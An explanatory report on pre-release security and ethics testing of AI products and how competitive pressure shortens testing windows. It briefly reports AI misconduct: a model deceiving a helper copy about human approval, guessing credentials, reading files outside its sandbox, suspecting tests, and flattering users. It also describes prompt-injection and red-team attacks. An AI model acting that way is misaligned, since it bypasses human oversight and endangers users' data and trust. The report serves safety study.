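# Commercial pressure and security and ethics testing in fast AI release cycles

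## What is tested before an AI product is released, and by whom?

AI companies compete to release models and products quickly, which limits the time they have to test for security flaws and harmful behavior. In security testing, people try to make a system leak data, take unauthorized actions or ignore its instructions. In ethics testing, they look for ways its use harms people, for example through bias, dangerous advice, manipulation or emotional dependence.

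A handful of developers, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train the large language models behind these products. Many more companies pay for access to one of those models instead of training their own, and build products on it, such as a help desk or a tool that summarizes medical notes. Both groups need to test, but they test different things at different times.

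### From raw text to a public model

Developing a model starts with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts a very large neural network until it predicts well how a text continues. Staff can inspect and filter the training documents at this stage, but the assistant that customers will use does not exist yet. The developer produces it in post-training, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in two parts. The developer first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

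Testers can start during training, because developers save copies of the model as it proceeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, sold with stricter and looser safeguards) covers tests on such copies throughout post-training and a review of the training exercises. The review found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model had started doing this in other computer-use exercises too, and Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

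Before a release, the developer combines its changes into a candidate version. In 2025 OpenAI put candidates through automated tests of ability and personality, then hands-on sessions with experienced staff, then safety tests, and finally a trial with a small number of users. The most capable models also went through red teaming and a check for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons.

Employees often use a new model before the public does, which can reveal behavior that test designers would be unlikely to anticipate. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic and found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a second copy of the model, working as a helper, refused to post a code review without a human's approval. The first copy then started another helper and told it that a human was speaking.

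A company may also release a product to the public in stages, which is called a staged rollout. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Each later update is a new candidate for release.

### From a model to a product

Suppose an airline wants a customer-service assistant. Its product team of engineers, designers and managers takes a finished model, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the booking records and perhaps lets it issue refunds. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) divide the life of such a system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They argue that review can start well before there is a system to attack. At inception,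 for instance, a critic can ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be able to do. They criticize many companies for testing only what they have already built.

The airline cannot rely only on the developer's results. Anthropic ran most of its alignment tests (tests for deception, rule-breaking and similar behavior) on the model under various instructions, not on particular products. The risk also depends on the use. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft point out that the same model can help with creative writing or summarize patient records, and that a mistake is far more serious in the second job. In one of their operations, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that ran those functions,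 and used the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the functions and data were part of the product.

### Two tests of one assistant

To test the security of the airline's assistant, a tester might send the airline an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last ten customers' bookings to a given address. An employee then asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. If the assistant forwards the bookings, the attack has worked. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are reading.

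In an ethics test, the tester might play a customer who has no intention of attacking the system. The customer wants to change a flight after a death in the family and, three messages in, hints at not wanting to go on living. The tester checks whether the assistant notices, and whether it responds with care or keeps quoting the fare rules.

The security result is fairly easy to read, since the bookings either leaked or did not. Judging the other conversation requires someone who knows something about people in crisis. Partly for this reason, different teams tend to do the two kinds of testing. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. The team later took on harmful content as well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on a separate Office of Responsible AI to help define what counts as harm. Gillespie, Shaw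 and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that testers elsewhere may belong to a responsible-AI group, a trust-and-safety division or the legal department. Those who come from engineering often have little training in languages, law, history or ethics.

Dividing testing between a security team and an ethics team makes sense because the work requires different skills, but some failures involve both. For example, if a stranger can use an email to make an AI assistant insult a grieving customer, each team may see the failure as the other's responsibility.

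### Four ways to look for failures

In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said an earlier model had undergone internal evaluations, internal red teaming and attacks by outsiders. User trials are the other common method, and each of the four methods misses different problems.

In **red teaming**, people, sometimes using software, attack or provoke a system to find its failures before others do. The color comes from Prussian army war games, which marked the enemy's pieces red in the early nineteenth century. In American military simulations during the Cold War, the red side represented the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams against its own classified computer systems. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI companies adopted the term, somewhat loosely, for trying to make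 a model misbehave.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reduces a typical red-teaming exercise to gathering a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the model, inviting them to draw out bad behavior, and using what they find to fix that model and test the next. The group may consist of employees, hired experts, low-paid contract workers or volunteers; more than 2,000 people attacked language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Smaller companies that cannot afford their own red team may buy the service from specialist firms.

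Red teamers can find kinds of failure that nobody had listed, but they cannot show that a system is safe. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, while a failed one proves very little, yet companies and the public still tend to treat "red-teamed" as a guarantee of safety.

**Automated evaluations** run a prepared set of prompts through the model and score the answers. They are easy to repeat and allow comparison between versions. Regression tests, which check that old failures have not returned, are normally automated evaluations. But a prepared set contains only the harms its makers had in mind, so good scores can mislead. On a fixed collection of 1,804 prompt injections, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate (the share of attacks that produce the failure) of 0.1% for a single attempt. Gray Swan, a security company, then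 tested it with an automated attacker that the company had trained on the test scenarios themselves. In coding tasks, 56.9% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, or 12.8% once Anthropic switched on a further layer of protection. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one would be, which is fair, since a real attacker would not get 200 tries at a scenario it had trained on.

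When a request looks like risky cybersecurity work, Anthropic's safeguards pass it to an older model. Every successful attack went through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that the new model answered itself led to one. Testing only the new model would therefore have shown no successful attacks, even though the system as a whole was vulnerable.

**User trials** give a candidate system to some real users and show what people actually do with it, which red teamers can only guess. But the measurements are often crude, such as thumbs up or down, which of two answers people prefer, or how much they use the system. An assistant that flatters people can score well on all of these. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that trial users had liked, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

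**External evaluation** is testing by an organization that did not build the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three organizations that tested Anthropic's November release beforehand: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the evaluation group METR, and Frontier Design. Anthropic concedes that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment meant to contain it.

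Developers decide what outside testers can see. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is probably safer than testing a weaker one, but METR's results still describe a slightly different model.

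### What a test result can stop

A release gate is a point in development that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. A blocking evaluation is a test the system must pass to get through the gate, while the results of other tests are only recorded. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that its blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts served more to track progress, so a bad result on one of them would not by itself have delayed a release. After the flattery episode, the company promised to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

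Developers can also require a model to pass tests before it reaches the stage of public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use.

Even a numerical condition leaves room for judgment. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with weakened safety training by having it run simulated influence campaigns on social media. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and the people it manipulated were simulated. These objections are reasonable, but they meant the decision still rested with the company, as it had before the test.

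The public learns about this testing mainly through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers can be frank in them. Anthropic's card of September 2026, which runs to more than 200 pages, includes several measures on which the new model did worse than an older one. But the developer writes the card and chooses what goes in. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left out two observations it considered minor, both made by outside testers, because describing them needed a third party's approval.

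### Why testing is never finished

Most AI products have a new release every few weeks. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and by the end of the month had extended Astra's system card to two more models and a line of always-on agents. Smaller updates are releases too. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major changes to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it suspects that several changes that each looked good alone combined to produce the flattery. The airline has reason to test again after every such update to the underlying model, even if its own team has not changed any code.

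No one can test a language model exhaustively. A short program that returns the weekday for any date in the twentieth century has 36,525 possible inputs, and a tester can check them all. A language model accepts any text. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages just ten tokens long, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. The same message can also produce different answers, since most products pick each word partly at random.

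Testers sample conversations, and sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the probability that *n* independent test conversations show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with one failure in about 3,300 conversations, so a product that handles a million conversations a day could fail about 300 times a day. Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize, and regards this as an inherent limit of the method.

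The arithmetic is also optimistic, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, which has become less certain with recent models. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

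## Why does competition shorten safety testing?

No amount of testing can prove a system safe, so the company has to decide when to stop. It gets the revenue from an early release, while other people bear much of the damage if the release goes wrong.

### What a delay costs, and who benefits from it

A company that delays a release for testing loses sales, and some of those customers never come back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons. People who have built their work around one assistant find it inconvenient to switch, especially once it has learned their habits. Early users also supply prompts and corrections that help the developer improve the product, which attracts more users. And a developer with a better model can use it to program the next one.

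Much of the benefit of extra testing goes to people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but may not harm the company that built the tool. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants rather than the buyer. Economists call such harms externalities, and a company that cares only about profit will spend too little on preventing them.

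Companies also can't see the accidents that testing prevents. If a red teamer finds a flaw and engineers fix it, nobody learns whether an attacker would have found it, but the sales lost by delaying the release for testing appear in the accounts either way.

### Two companies and four weeks: an invented example

Suppose two companies have rival products ready, and each can release now or test for four more weeks. The numbers in this example are invented. The extra testing cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%. A failure costs the company $100 million and outsiders $900 million, so testing saves the company $6 million on average and outsiders $54 million.

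A company loses $20 million in profit if it waits and its rival ships. The rival gains $16 million of this from customers who switch, and neither company gets the other $4 million. If both companies wait, no customers switch, and each company loses only the $4 million. The table shows one company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both shipping now.

| | Rival ships now | Rival waits |
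|---|---|---|
| **Company ships now** | 0 | +16 |
| **Company waits** | −14 | +2 |

If the rival ships, waiting saves the company $6 million but costs it $20 million, a net loss of $14 million. If the rival waits, the company gains $2 million by waiting too, or $16 million by shipping. Shipping is $14 million better in both cases, so both companies ship, although each would have preferred that both wait. Outsiders face $108 million more in expected losses than if both had waited.

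If each company also had to pay for the outsiders' losses, waiting would save it $60 million and leave it $40 million better off overall, whatever its rival did. Waiting would be the better choice even if the company paid for only part of the harm, as long as a failure cost it more than about $333 million, a third of the total.

The example also shows why a delay is hard to defend afterwards. If 100 companies each did the four weeks of testing, about 90 would have had no failure even without it, four would fail despite it, and six would avoid a failure because of it. All 100 would lose sales, and none of the 96 without a failure could tell whether it was one of the six.

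### When would both companies wait?

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, call this kind of situation a collective action problem. Everyone would do better if everyone were careful, but each company expects to gain by being less careful. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, a company does better by being careful itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

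where *a* is its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from shared care, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when nobody is careful.

In the invented example, the left side is 14 less than the right, whatever *p* is, so both companies would ship even if they trusted each other completely. Trust matters only when the reward for shipping alone falls. If that reward were $1 million instead of $16 million, each company would wait, provided it thought its rival was at least 94% likely to wait too.

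The heads of two leading developers have described preferences much like those in the table. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

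Treating competition as a single-round game probably overstates the problem, because companies meet again with every release and can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate against its haste. Askell and colleagues also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and admit that this may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business researchers think latecomers often do better.

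### Safety as something to trade for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older paper, models the race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

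Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1, which means that safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

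Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. For *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities raises the danger because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

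The finding about information depends on teams choosing their safety level once, with no chance to react. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies keep developing until they decide to stop for good. The race ends at a definite point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but both may race forever if they find out only after a long delay. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a company that overestimates its rival may also do harm by putting too much into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

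### Choosing a release date

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race for one prize, which is not much like a company deciding whether to release this month's update. The model of Choi and colleagues is closer, with two companies that can each release in the first period, or test first and decide in the second. If one company releases before the other, it keeps more than half the market even after its rival follows.

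Choi and colleagues first consider tests that would catch every unsafe product, and assume that releasing early loses money on average because of the risk. The companies would then earn the most in total if both tested first. If the advantage of being first is large enough, both release early anyway. If it is somewhat smaller, two outcomes are stable: both wait, or both release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. This case is more hopeful, because each company would wait if it had a believable assurance that its rival would too.

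Competition can also delay a release when a company's own tests reveal little. Each company may then wait for its rival's customers to discover the problems, even though the two would earn more in total by releasing earlier. Competition speeds up a release when being first is valuable, in-house tests are informative and the risk is moderate.

The model assumes that a first release shows at once whether the product is safe and that withdrawing it ends the harm, which limits how far the result applies. Withdrawing an assistant stops it from giving bad advice, but doesn't recover medical records that someone has already stolen.

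### Races toward catastrophe

Several models deal with disasters that would ruin every developer at once. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap and finds that a large enough private liability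 removes it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how much competition could matter, but it doesn't test whether labs actually behave this way.

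Fear of a shared disaster can also restrain companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies choosing their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, pacing is a stable outcome but racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while before releasing it.

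The same reasoning suggests that companies guard less against ordinary failures than catastrophic ones. In this model, a company is careful because failure threatens its own future profits. A leaked database or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice may be terrible for the people involved, but it rarely threatens the company's survival, let alone its rival's. The low-risk case therefore probably applies to most of what red teamers find before a release.

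There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. That fits the theory, but the main findings came from exploratory rather than preregistered analysis. Every version of the game also included a rival, so the experiment cannot show how safely people would have played without one.

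### When does the market reward safety?

A common reply is that unsafe products are bad for business because customers leave, the company's reputation suffers and victims sue. Anthropic's prospectus for investors supports part of this. In it, the company warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Each agency's accidents damage its own reputation or lead to fines, so an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competition therefore pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because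 it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

This is a good reason to expect competition to help in some markets. However, the companies in Tsoy's model choose how much to spend on safety but not when to release, so none of them can gain a month's lead by skipping tests. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and considers only errors that more training data can steadily reduce.

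Askell and colleagues argue that the market rewards safety only if a company knows how safe its product is, and customers can find out and care enough to buy something else or pay less if it is unsafe. The company must also lose money when its product causes harm, through lost sales, fines or lawsuits. They think drug companies do not race to skip trials, even though being early is valuable, because regulation, liability and customers' choices make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

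An airline that buys a customer-service assistant meets these conditions fairly well. If the assistant leaks bookings, the airline suffers, probably finds out and can change supplier. But someone whose photograph a stranger puts into an image generator may not be a customer at all, and so has no contract to cancel. Customers also sometimes reward a harmful product because they like it, as trial users did when they preferred OpenAI's flattering update in 2025. Markets are therefore likely to encourage security testing that protects business customers more than ethics testing that protects everyone else.

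AI companies partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careless company's mistake can therefore hurt its more careful rivals, so the careless company bears only part of the harm it causes.

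Making companies pay for all the harm they cause can lead them to delay a release too long. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a company ignores that extra gain when deciding whether to delay. Choi and colleagues calculate that a company with no competitors makes the right choice when its liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the customers' gain for each dollar of profit. If customers gain as much as the company does, the company should pay for half the harm. In the invented example, that liability would still make both companies wait.

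### Commercial pressure in 2026

Three developments in 2026 have made waiting more expensive: stock-market listings, huge spending commitments and cheap rivals.

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June. It raised a record sum of more than $85 billion and reached a value of $1.77 trillion on its first day, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. It quoted business professor David Hsu, who said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

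OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By December 1 the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Needing to attract investors gives OpenAI an obvious reason to want its next model out on time. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

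The rivalry is about more than money. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI's researchers attempted a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumors that Anthropic had already solved it, and in September they celebrated their model's solution.

The spending is easier to connect to testing time, because a company has to keep paying its bills while it holds a model back for testing. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The SpaceX contract alone costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3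 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while much of the cost is fixed.

Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and that its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its stock rose. But he put its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

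Companies also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These can be cheaper to use, and Mills notes that some customers consider them safer. If OpenAI or Anthropic delays a release, its customers can switch to these models. In theory, more openness could have the opposite effect. Gan calculates that if every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. In practice, labs publish late and withhold a good deal.

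Going public may put less pressure on Anthropic than expected, because the founders will keep control and ordinary shareholders will not be able to force a release. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get its models to help build its next ones.

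## How long do testers get before a release?

Developers under commercial pressure have a reason to keep testing short, and they often don't publish how long testing takes. The public figures range from three working days to more than two months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### What the published dates mean

A testing window starts when testers first get access to a version of the system and ends when they finish testing it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the dates that developers and outside evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors, but it quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for almost every entry.

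Some entries describe something other than a testing window. In August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, but it did not say how long they had access. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release on August 7. It spent three weeks on the evaluation and shared preliminary results on August 1. Its testing window could accurately be reported as either three or four weeks.

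After testing, the developer needs time to interpret the results and decide whether to change its plans. OpenAI had six days between METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 and the release. It released o1-preview, an earlier model, three days after METR stopped testing it in September 2024.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to publish how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write it. They worry that in-house and outside testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgments more likely. Results that arrive the day before a launch can still go into the system card but are unlikely to change the product.

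### Documented windows, 2023 to 2026

Most of the figures in this table come from miclchen, and those for GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Working days are Mondays to Fridays, including public holidays. Most of the counts are approximate.

| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022, length of access undisclosed | Unknown |
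| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Early March until release, then on into June | Up to 50 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
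| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
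| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red teams | More than a month from June 3 | 25 |

OpenAI said METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but neither organization explained the difference.

Less information is available about the newest models. OpenAI described the work of four private red teams on GPT-6 Astra without saying when they started or how long they took. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, but none on Astra, any Mythos or Fable model, or any version of Gemini. Comparable figures for Gemini 4 and the Mythos and Fable models do not seem to be public, though Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

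### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and that testing had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, and attributes the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

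The newspaper also reported that OpenAI was skipping some of its slowest tests. The company had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by giving models extra training to find out how dangerous they could become. This requires specialized, custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

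OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. It also said no standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's 15 days or three weeks with o3 was longer than "just days" suggests. The report could still be right, because OpenAI has not published how long its staff or most outside groups had to test, and some testers may have had much less time than METR. But "six months" probably describes OpenAI's whole testing program for GPT-4, so comparing it with one evaluator's few days with a later model exaggerates the drop in testing time.

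### Have the windows become shorter?

METR got more time to test OpenAI's models during the period when the newspaper's sources said testing time was cut. It had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, and about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6.

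Different testers can also have very different windows for the same model, so comparisons between models depend on which tester's window is used. The UK institute began attacking the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and another product in May 2025 and met with OpenAI roughly once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That was about two months before METR received GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks testing the model with more than 70 experts.

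Because some testing windows are undisclosed, typical windows could be shorter or longer than the table suggests. They would be shorter if developers mostly publish windows they are comfortable with, and longer if evaluators mostly mention time when they had too little of it. METR, for example, wrote in its o3 report that the work took "only three weeks".

Evaluators may need a developer's approval to publish their reports, so what the public learns about testing time depends partly on the developer. METR (2026) did not report how long it had to test GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI removed the testing dates.

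Since late 2024, several outside evaluators have had about a week or less to test major models, while a few have had a month or more. These figures don't establish a steady decline in testing time, and too little is known about GPT-4's testing to say how much less time evaluators get now than in 2023.

### The 20-business-day standard

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that testers often need at least that long to assess "substantially novel systems".

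The recommended 20 business days equal four calendar weeks. Of the windows in the table with a known length, only those for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 are long enough. GPT-5 comes close, since METR received it 20 working days before the release but spent only about 15 of them on the evaluation. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time, and the US government's AI testing center had a one-week window for the same model.

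The long window for GPT-5.6 covers only part of its testing. The four private teams attacked its safeguards and did not measure what the model could do. OpenAI gave no dates for the tests by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute. Some of the private teams' attacks may also have come too late to affect the main decision, the US government's clearance of the model for public release. Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* reports that the clearance came on June 26. The private teams had been working for a little over three weeks by then, and the release followed about two weeks later.

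Four weeks can now be longer than the gap between releases. Anthropic published three system cards in June and July 2026, 15 and 18 working days apart. An evaluator with 20 working days for each model would at times have had to test two at once.

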